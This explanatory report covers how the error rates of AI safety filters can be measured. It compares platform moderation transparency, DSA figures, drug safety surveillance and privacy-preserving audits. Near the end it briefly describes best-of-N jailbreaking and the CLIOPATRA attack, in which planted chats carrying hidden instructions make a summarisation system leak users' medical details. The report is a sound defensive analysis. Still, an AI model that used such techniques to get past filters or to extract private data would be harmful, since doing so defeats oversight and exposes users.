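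The spam also makes it hard to tell how much precision has improved. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90% but excludes large spam attacks. Meta doesn't mention this exclusion in its definition of the new measure. If spam is easier to judge than other content, including more of it would raise precision even if moderation hadn't changed.

Meta also calculated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in the third quarter of 2025. The filter in the example wrongly flags about the same share of harmless conversations, yet its precision is 8%, against about 90% for Meta. The base-rate effect explains the gap, because posts that break Facebook's rules are much more common than harmful conversations are in the example. An AI provider's filter with a precision of 8% may therefore make errors on harmless use as rarely as Meta's moderation does.

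Averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025. If false positives doubled for three days, the quarterly total would rise by only about 3%.

Fewer removals could also mean that moderation misses more violating content. Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged after the new policy, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in eighteen months.

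| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | higher than in Q1 | changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely changes in reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection technology |
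| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

So part of the rise was a side effect of making fewer mistakes, and part came from a change in how reviewers labeled the samples. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. Meta could find out by having its newly trained reviewers regrade some older samples. Such regrading became more important in 2026, when Meta began using AI tools to help measure prevalence. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta credits better enforcement for a fall in nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, but that is the first report for which it had planned to use the new tools.

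Prevalence also can't show the effect of relaxing a rule. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had loosened the company's hate speech policies. Once Meta permits a post, views of it no longer count toward prevalence, even if the people who see it find it just as harmful.

### Error rates required by law

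In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes the company's reply as non-committal. Facebook argued that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although it already used them internally. Meta did not publish its global precision until December 2025.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and very large platforms must break the figures down by official EU language. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announces the publication of the first reports that follow a common template, which were due in February 2026.

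Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Accuracy, precision and recall together also reveal what kind of material a platform tested, because only one share of violating content is consistent with all three:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

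The last column of the table gives the result, assuming that each platform calculated its three figures from the same set of decisions.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 75% |
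| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The platforms didn't measure the same thing. If 96% of the material behind TikTok's figures broke the rules, it can't be a random sample of posts. It may consist mainly of content that TikTok's systems or users had already flagged. In that case, the 94% recall leaves out most violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's 52% may be more realistic, even though it looks much worse, because it seems to come from material in which violations are rare.

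Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same decisions. A precision of 94% and a recall of 95% mean about 12 errors for every 100 correct flags, so accuracy would have to be at least about 89%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or used a different sample for each figure.

One possible explanation for YouTube's near-zero recall for users' content is that it counts only the violations that software removed by itself. YouTube normally sends videos that its systems detect to human reviewers. YouTube's accuracy is still 98.9%, but a system that flagged nothing would be just as accurate.

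The law allows some of this variation. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found several ways Reddit could report its recall that would fit the Act's wording. The choice could matter as much for an AI filter. If people had reported two of the 100 misses in the example, and the provider counted only those two, it could announce a recall of 99.8% instead of 90%.

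Platforms also differed in whether they broke down their figures by language. Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 official languages, and X did so for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. A breakdown by language would be useful for AI filters too.

The DSA requires platforms to send an explanation of each moderation decision to a public database, which outsiders can compare with the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison. YouTube had reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. LinkedIn had reported four million, and the database contained 150,000. Facebook's two records differed by only about 7%.

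An earlier EU law on child sexual abuse material is a closer precedent for AI filters because it concerns private messages. From 2021, it temporarily allowed email and messaging services to scan for such material despite EU privacy law, if they reported the number and share of false positives for each technology. The European Commission reviewed the companies' reports in December 2023. It found the data insufficient to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, though it saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate. In 2024, the EU extended the law until 3 April 2026.

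### Auditing the figures

The accounting firm EY audited Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021. Its opinion, included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), was that the metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects", based on specified criteria. Meta (2022) lists the controls that the assessment covered, including those for collecting prevalence data, moving it between systems, combining it and reporting it.

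This is good evidence that Meta calculated its metrics as it said it would, but it doesn't show whether the company chose the right things to measure. An auditor could find Facebook's prevalence figure fairly stated even if Facebook caught only 5% of hate speech.

Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) describes how Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed Google's method by reading company documents, interviewing its data scientists and analysing summary data. Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible" and disclosed that Google commissioned and funded the work. A review like this can find a flaw in the sampling plan, but it is less likely to find errors in the data or videos that Google's reviewers labelled wrongly.

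The DSA requires very large platforms to undergo an outside audit every year. KPMG (2026) compared the results and found that they were steadily improving, but that platforms still struggled with content moderation and transparency reporting.

### What carries over to AI filters

An AI provider can measure precision in almost the same way as Meta, by regrading a random sample of flags instead of removals. Random sampling is less useful for measuring misses. A sample of 100,000 views would contain about 85 violations at YouTube's 2024 rate, while 100,000 unflagged conversations in the example would contain one miss. Random sampling for misses is therefore better suited to more common harms, such as harassment, than to requests for help with weapons.

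A provider could publish its definitions with little effort. It should state which policy it applied, how it chose the sample and who graded it. For that sample, it should also publish the numbers of correct flags, wrongful blocks, misses and harmless conversations left alone, because readers may not be able to tell from percentages alone what it tested. If TikTok had published these counts, readers could see without a formula that nearly all the material broke the rules.

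An outside audit could go further than Meta's did. The auditor could regrade part of the sample without seeing the original labels, which would test the graders as well as the calculations. The auditor could also look for traffic that had bypassed the filter, a check that accountants would call a test of completeness.

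## How does drug safety surveillance compare?

Drug regulators also have to find rare failures in products that millions of people already use. Companies test new drugs in clinical trials before approval, but most trials are too small to reveal rare harms. By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a particular reaction, the true rate of that reaction could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, about 1,000 of every million people who later took the drug would have the reaction.

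Trials also leave out some of the people most at risk. Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, note that the main obesity trials of semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) excluded people with recent major depression or past suicide attempts. Those trials could provide little evidence on whether the drug made vulnerable people suicidal. Studies after approval can detect such harms because they cover more people, from a broader population, over a longer period (*New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*).

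### Reports without a denominator

In spontaneous reporting, a patient, doctor or manufacturer who suspects that a medicine has harmed someone sends a report to the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about six million reports a year in seven databases, covering medicines and the other products it oversees. In March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, according to its *FDA Launches New Adverse Event Look-Up Tool* (2026).

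Reports of adverse drug reactions can't show how often a drug causes harm, because they don't show how many people took it without trouble. Most reactions also go unreported. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

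A regulator can't correct for underreporting by multiplying its reports by a fixed number, because the studies' estimates varied too much. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions.

The share of cases that people report can also differ between two products that a regulator wants to compare. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues, 2026) searched the health records of Spain's Valencia region for cases of this rare nerve disorder within 42 days of vaccination and compared them with the cases in the region's reporting system.

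| Vaccine type | Cases in health records | Cases reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoviral (AstraZeneca, Janssen) | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| mRNA (Pfizer, Moderna) | 51 | 8 | 16% |

Per dose, the disorder was 2.8 times as common after the adenoviral vaccines, but from the reports alone it would have appeared about 11 times as common. Doctors probably reported more of the adenoviral cases because the product information for those vaccines came to list the disorder as a possible side effect. Some cases would have occurred without vaccination, so not every unreported case was a failure of the system.

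Publicity has a similar effect. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding Following a Generic Medication Switch* examines side-effect reports in New Zealand about the antidepressant venlafaxine. These reports averaged six a month before any news coverage, about 25 after print stories, and 79 during the four months when television covered the subject. A viral post about a filter absurdly blocking a question could likewise multiply complaints.

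### Looking for an unusual mix of reports

Without a denominator, analysts can still compare reports with other reports. If a drug doesn't cause a reaction, that reaction should make up about the same share of the drug's reports as it does of reports on all drugs. Disproportionality analysis searches for reactions whose share is unusually large. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple measure for this:

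PRR = (*a* / *n*) / (*c* / *m*)

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and *n* is the total number of reports on the drug. The letters *c* and *m* are the same counts across all drugs in the database. Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal, meaning a possible hazard worth investigating, if there were at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The last condition makes it unlikely that the difference is due to chance.

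By August 2023, the World Health Organization's database held 36,172,078 reports, of which 77,266 (0.214%) mentioned suicidal thoughts. Of the 30,527 reports for semaglutide, 94 (0.308%) mentioned them, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 1.44. At the database's overall rate, about 65 of the semaglutide reports would have mentioned suicidal thoughts.

This isn't a signal under the 2001 rule, but Schoretsanitis and colleagues counted it as one because they used looser thresholds. They calculated the reporting odds ratio and a related measure, the information component, which is zero when a reaction is reported as often as expected. For a signal, the 95% range had to lie above 1 for the odds ratio and above 0 for the information component. Semaglutide met both conditions, with an odds ratio of 1.45 (range 1.18 to 1.77) and an information component of 0.53 (range 0.19 to 0.78).

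The result also depends on the comparison group. Compared with dapagliflozin, another diabetes drug, semaglutide had a ratio of 5.6. For suicide attempts, its ratio against all drugs was 0.16, but this doesn't show that semaglutide prevents them, because when a drug has many reports of nausea, every other reaction makes up a smaller share of its reports.

Other analyses have produced conflicting results. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found no signal for suicidal thoughts in US reports on semaglutide or similar obesity drugs. *Neuropsychiatric Safety of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Tirzepatide*, a review, cites another analysis of US reports that found a suicide-related ratio of 2.55 among people taking semaglutide to lose weight.

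Most signals reflect reactions that are already known. When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 new drugs with many reports, they got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions and 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, which left about 80 to investigate. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that the method can't establish causes or rank drugs by risk, and that many published analyses overstate their findings.

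An outsider who collected complaints about a filter could make the same calculation. Suppose the filter in the example draws 200 complaints in a month, 10 of them about chemistry coursework. The next month, a new version draws 80 complaints, 12 about chemistry coursework. The share about coursework has risen from 5% to 15%, so the new version's PRR relative to the old one is 3. Chi-squared is 7.9, and the result meets all three conditions for a signal.

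If both versions handled 10 million conversations, however, chemistry complaints rose only from 10 to 12, which could easily be chance. The ratio is high mainly because all other complaints fell from 190 to 68, so the new filter may have improved everywhere except in chemistry.

The provider knows how many conversations each version handled, so it can avoid this mistake by calculating complaints per conversation. The PRR is still useful as a second measure. If a new report button doubled the number of complaints of every kind, complaints per conversation would double too, but the PRR would stay the same.

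### Searching health records

Active surveillance searches existing health data for harm, so it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a drug. The FDA's Sentinel System uses insurance claims and medical records. These include people who took a drug without any problem, so they supply the denominator that reports lack, the number of people who took the drug. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*, the system is gathering new data on about 138.7 million people, and 123 of its drug studies have contributed to FDA actions or discussions since 2016.

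The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that insurers and health systems keep these records themselves, so the FDA doesn't collect them all in one place. They convert the records to a shared format and remove or mask details that directly identify patients. To answer a question from the FDA, each organization runs an analysis program on its own data and sends only de-identified results to a coordinating centre. The centre also checks whether each organization's data are complete, consistent and in line with its previous update.

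Sentinel helped settle the question about suicidal thoughts. Semaglutide is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, one of a class of drugs that treat diabetes and obesity. In July 2023, the FDA began investigating after it received reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking these drugs.

Single trials had too few cases to show whether the drugs increased suicidal thoughts. In trials of liraglutide, another drug in the class, nine of 3,384 patients on the drug reported suicidal thoughts, compared with two of 1,941 on a placebo. The rate was about 2.6 times as high on the drug, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The FDA therefore pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour (*FDA Requests Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning*, 2026).

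The Sentinel study, *Association of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists with Intentional Self-Harm* by Kuzucan, Tran and colleagues, followed 1.16 million people with type 2 diabetes who had just started a GLP-1 drug. The researchers compared them with people who had just started one of two other kinds of diabetes drug, because patients with the same disease make a fairer comparison than the general public. They also weighted the patients to make the groups more similar in other recorded characteristics.

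| New users of | Intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| GLP-1 drugs | 1.13 |
| SGLT-2 inhibitors | 1.22 |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.37 |

The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives a hazard ratio of 0.93 against SGLT-2 inhibitors. A hazard ratio compares two groups' risk at any given time. The 95% range, 0.81 to 1.08, rules out more than a small increase in risk.

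In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from Wegovy and two similar obesity drugs. The warning had been there since the drugs were approved and was based on experience with older weight-loss medicines.

The Sentinel study measured self-harm in people with diabetes, but most of the semaglutide reports in the global database concerned suicidal thoughts, and only about a quarter came from people known to be taking the drug for diabetes. The pooled trials covered suicidal thoughts, but some excluded patients with serious mental illness. Together, the two studies make a general increase in risk unlikely, though they are less reassuring about people with a history of depression.

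### Studies that companies have to run

If the FDA finds that reports and active surveillance would not be enough to answer a question, Section 505(o) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows it to require a manufacturer to run a study or clinical trial after approval. The FDA must also by law screen incoming reports regularly, and it publishes the potential signals it finds, as FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals* explains.

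AI providers mostly decide for themselves which questions to study. Anthropic published how much biology fallbacks fell on Fable 5 but gave no figure for how the same update affected misses. A regulator with a power like the FDA's could have required the company to estimate both effects before keeping the change.

### Diagnostic tests and AI medical devices

AI safety filters are more like diagnostic tests, including AI systems that read medical scans, than like medicines. Filters and tests both produce false positives and false negatives, while a medicine's side effects are not classification errors.

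A diagnostic test's misses are easier to find than a safety filter's. Suppose an AI device reads 100,000 scans, of which 500 show cancer, and misses 50 of those. If 40 of the 50 patients develop symptoms within two years, their hospitals can check the original scans and count 40 misses. They would estimate recall at 450 out of 490, or 92%, close to the true 90%. A filter's misses are almost never discovered, so the same calculation would give a recall close to 100%.

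The FDA has begun to ask how AI medical devices perform after approval. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that many of these devices have mainly been tested on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". A device's performance can drift as patients, equipment or clinical practice change. The FDA asked companies and hospitals which measures they use, how they divide work between human experts and automatic monitoring, and what triggers a closer evaluation. It described the request as a basis for discussion, not guidance. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the agency's longer shift from an early idea for a separate approval route for adaptive algorithms to recommendations that cover a device's whole life and include continuous monitoring.

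The FDA's new database was due to include device reports by the end of May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the database's launch did not change what companies have to report. The database makes known failures easier to look up, but it can't show how often devices make mistakes because the reports still lack a denominator.

AI providers could usefully answer the FDA's question about triggers. A provider could state before launch, for example, that it will audit its filter if the flag rate moves by a tenth in a week or if graded precision falls by half. The provider would then find it harder to explain away an awkward change.

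### The systems side by side

| | Medicines | AI medical devices | AI safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports problems | patients, doctors, manufacturers | manufacturers, hospitals, patients | wrongly blocked users, but hardly anyone for misses |
| Denominator | missing from reports, available in health records | number of scans or tests, in hospital or company records | number of conversations, in the provider's log |
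| Signal test | disproportionality analysis | change in the device's inputs or outputs | change in flags, graded samples or complaints |
| Confirming study | pooled trials, or a comparison of patients in health records | comparison with later diagnoses | graded random samples, which are precise for wrongful blocks but not for misses |
| Power to compel | the FDA can require studies after approval | the FDA requires reports and can order studies of some devices | no equivalent written for filters |

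The denominator is easier to get for filters than for drugs, because a provider already has the kind of complete usage record that the FDA had to build Sentinel to obtain. The provider also rarely has to investigate what caused a wrongful block, because the log shows that the filter stopped the request. It still has to determine whether the blocked requests were harmless, but graders can usually judge that from a few hundred conversations.

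### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison is weaker for misses, partly because drugs don't face adversaries. If a million people take a drug safely, that is strong evidence about the next million similar patients. A million requests without a known miss are much weaker evidence about the next million, because attackers look for whatever the filter fails to catch. The FDA can also release reports in real time because publicizing a side effect doesn't make it more common, whereas a provider that published misses in real time would teach attackers what works.

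A drug also stays the same long enough to study. The Sentinel study of GLP-1 drugs used eight years of data, and two and a half years passed between the start of the investigation and the FDA's decision. Anthropic, by contrast, retrained filters on Fable 5 in July and August 2026 and released Fable 5.1 with a retuned one in September. If the provider in the example handled 10 million conversations a month and changed its filter every week, each version would screen about 2.3 million. An audit of 1.2 million unflagged conversations, which would give a recall estimate between 84% and 95%, would require reading about half of the conversations that version let through. Running older conversations through the latest version would enlarge the sample, but it would not include the attacks that people invented in response to that version.

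The hardest difference to overcome is that misuse a filter misses may leave no record of harm that can be traced back to it. Sentinel can compare drugs because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone suspects a drug, and insurance claims list the same patients' prescriptions. Nothing similar connects a conversation with a crime. A bank's record of a fraudulent payment doesn't identify the conversation that helped the fraudster, and a request for help with a weapon may never lead to an injury.

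### Would a similar system work for AI?

The strongest reason to build a system like Sentinel anyway is that outsiders can't compare providers' error rates, because each company now chooses its own definitions, samples and dates. A regulator could send every provider the same policy and the same grading program. Each provider would run the program on its own logs and return only the counts of correct flags and wrongful blocks. In principle, business customers that hold their own records could run the same program on them.

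Combining results would also reveal patterns that no single provider would notice. Suppose a new attack gets past the filters of five providers, and each finds two cases. No provider would reach the minimum of three cases that Evans and colleagues set for a signal, but together they would have ten.

One objection is that AI providers would be grading their own products, whereas the insurers in Sentinel didn't make the drugs they help to study. The coordinating centre's checks would reveal missing records or a sudden change, but probably not a grader that was consistently lenient. The regulator could reduce this problem by having outside experts regrade a random part of each sample, although the experts would have to read some users' conversations.

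Critics could also object that thieves would want to steal a shared collection of successful attacks. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing details only with each other and publishing totals, but the public would then have to trust figures it couldn't check. The objection that drug surveillance is too slow a model for filters is weaker, at least for wrongful blocks. Drug researchers may wait years for enough injuries to accumulate, but a filter logs a wrongful block within seconds.

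None of these replies helps much with misses, because if five providers each find few of them, combining their findings will still yield few. A shared system would mainly provide comparable figures for wrongful blocks and early warning of attacks that someone has already noticed.

Without a new law, participation would have to be voluntary. Sentinel began that way, and *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* describes how the FDA persuaded data holders to join by letting them help create the system and keep control of their data. But an insurer has little to lose if a drug turns out to be dangerous, while an AI provider could lose customers over a poor error rate. The providers with the best filters would probably join first, so the published average would make the industry look better than it is.

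## How much can be measured without reading people's conversations?

Most of the estimates so far require a person or a program to examine conversations, nearly all from people who did nothing wrong. In the example, graders read 500 flagged conversations, of which 459 were harmless, and the graders had to read 1.2 million unflagged ones to find 12 misses. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, and companies paste in unpublished code, so some customers sign contracts that forbid the provider to keep any of their conversations.

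### What remains under zero data retention

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider's filter checks each prompt and answer as it passes, but the provider doesn't store the text. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results under these contracts, so it can count flags. In the example, the provider could tell from the count alone that the false positive rate is at most about 0.11%.

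Anthropic's *API and data retention* also allows the company to keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention. Graders could use that text to measure precision. The unflagged text no longer exists, so nobody can audit it for misses or scan it again with a better model.

### The dispute over 30-day storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' clouds. The storage is meant to help defend against complex and novel attacks and to "identify and reduce false positives", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

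Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker tries hundreds of versions of the same prompt until the model answers one. The retention rule changed nothing for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can read them only through a controlled process, for instance after a conversation is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These limits protect users, but measuring recall requires random audits of unflagged conversations, which the policy neither mentions nor rules out.

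Many businesses disliked the rule. GitHub (2026) had to tell customers of its Copilot programming assistant that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models it offered, required data retention. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) cites a report by The Verge that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the model. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It also cites Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule.

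Regulated firms also faced a practical difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. They objected more to outsiders doing the review than to the review itself.

Anthropic relented on 1 September, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system it designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Flags go to the customer, whose staff review them.

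Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* later extended this option to Fable 5.2 and noted that the real-time filters still check all traffic. By December, Anthropic's documentation listed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as an available arrangement.

### When the customer has the verdicts

A customer's staff may well be better graders than the provider's, because they can find out whether a penetration tester had permission. Anthropic's announcement says human reviewers help by "clearing false positives", but it doesn't mention customers sending their verdicts back to Anthropic. Without those verdicts, Anthropic lacks the labels it needs to measure precision on this traffic.

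Suppose such an arrangement covers 3 million of the example's 10 million conversations, and flags and harmful use are spread evenly. The provider can grade the 7,630 flags on the other traffic, of which 630 are correct. It can't grade the remaining 3,270, so overall precision could be anywhere from 6% to 36%. The possible range for the false positive rate is still fairly narrow, between 0.07% and 0.103%. But about 30 of the 100 misses are in conversations the provider can't audit.

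A bank's security team probably does much more defensive work than the average user, so this traffic may not resemble the rest. Rather than assume it does, the provider could more safely ask each customer how many flags its staff reviewed and how many they judged wrong, since these counts would not reveal what anyone wrote.

Customers have a reason to be lenient, though. Confirming a flag means admitting that an employee or a thief misused the model, and the customer may fear losing access. The provider could check for leniency by planting its own harmful requests among the flags, without exposing anyone's private text.

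### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule, which was still in force at the time. Private Safety Processing uses automated systems to look for patterns across related conversations, which stay either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives only the category and severity of an alert.

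Customers can choose to share the text with OpenAI, for instance to appeal. OpenAI would therefore get some labels, but mostly for cases where customers expect to be cleared. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so OpenAI could still audit that traffic in the usual way.

OpenAI now offers several arrangements for business data. Under Safety Retention, its staff may read content that a classifier has flagged. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content, but only automated systems may review it unless the law requires otherwise. These systems may examine flagged content and "a sample of requests".

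| Arrangement | Who or what can examine the text | Wrongful blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 30-day storage | provider's programs, and its staff under access rules | precise estimate | estimate from a random audit |
| Zero data retention, nothing kept | nobody after the answer | upper limit from the flag count | no estimate |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's staff, for flagged text only | precise estimate | no estimate |
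| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's programs | estimate that depends on an AI grader | very unreliable estimate |
| Customer-held data | customer's staff and provider's programs | estimate if customers return verdicts | estimate if customers also check unflagged text |

If OpenAI's sample is random, an AI grader could search it for misses without anyone reading the conversations. But the AI grader in the earlier example produced about 110 false positives for every real miss, and under Private Retention experts can't read the text to remove them.

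*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's software can still read data that employees can't, since it has to decrypt the text to scan it. That is a fair criticism of the privacy claims, but it also means that much of what prevents measurement is contractual. If customers agreed, software that can search stored conversations for attacks could also count a filter's errors.

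### AI-written summaries

A provider can also have an AI model read the conversations and show its staff only summaries of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model writes a title and description for each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

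Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for both kinds of filter error. Claude scored a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two measures diverged, either Claude or the classifiers were probably wrong.

Clusters with many flags but low scores pointed to wrongful blocks. The classifiers had flagged people seeking help with their résumés, programmers whose questions bordered on security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. But they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

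This is a good way to find common mistakes, but it doesn't give error rates. The 31% would be the filter's recall on that cluster only if every conversation in it broke the rules. The researchers also treated Claude's scores as correct. They warn that Clio can't find rare cases, such as a single example of extreme misuse. If 50 of the example's misses fell in a cluster of 50,000 chemistry conversations, with the misses scoring 5 and the rest scoring 1, the cluster's average would be 1.004.

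Clio's safety investigations also drop some of its privacy protections. They omit the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Customers with zero data retention are excluded.

Summaries can leak private details even with the protections on. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. The hypothetical attacker knows a user's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the user's disease. The attacker submits many fake chats that resemble the user's and contain hidden instructions to reveal private details in the summary. If Clio drops clusters with fewer than 50 chats, the attacker submits 49, so the cluster appears only if the user's chat joins it. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no wrong answers.

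The attack's targets were synthetic, and it succeeded less often when the system analysed more chats. But the attack matters more now that outsiders can see such summaries. In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that lets external researchers study Claude's usage through Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, and published cluster summaries from it. Hired testers could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test didn't consider an outsider who plants conversations.

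### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. A procedure *M* has (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ in one record, and any set of results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

If *ε* is 1 and *δ* is 0, adding or removing your conversation can change the chance of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7.

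The guarantee reduces accuracy very little when the provider counts first and adds noise afterwards. One conversation can change the number of correct flags by at most one, so at *ε* = 1 the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. With a true count of 900, the published figure would be between 897 and 903 in 95% of cases. If the guarantee had to cover a user with up to 20 conversations, the range would widen to 840–960.

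But the noise is just as large for small counts, so a count of three wrongly blocked virologists could easily come out as zero or six. Adding noise also doesn't spare anyone from having their conversation examined, because the provider needs the true count first.

Users who don't trust the provider with the true count can add the noise themselves. Suppose the example's 10 million conversations come from 10 million users, and each user's device reports whether the conversation was harmful. At *ε* = 1, the device tells the truth with probability *p* = e/(1 + e), or 73%, and lies otherwise. The provider corrects for the known share of lies, but the estimated prevalence still has a standard error of

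√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1) = √(0.73 × 0.27 / 10,000,000) / 0.46 ≈ 0.03%

The standard error is three times the prevalence of 0.01%. The 1,000 harmful conversations add about 460 "yes" reports to about 2.7 million false ones, and the number of false reports varies by about 1,400 by chance. The provider would need about 9 billion users, more than the world's population, to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the prevalence. Attackers could also alter their devices to report "no".

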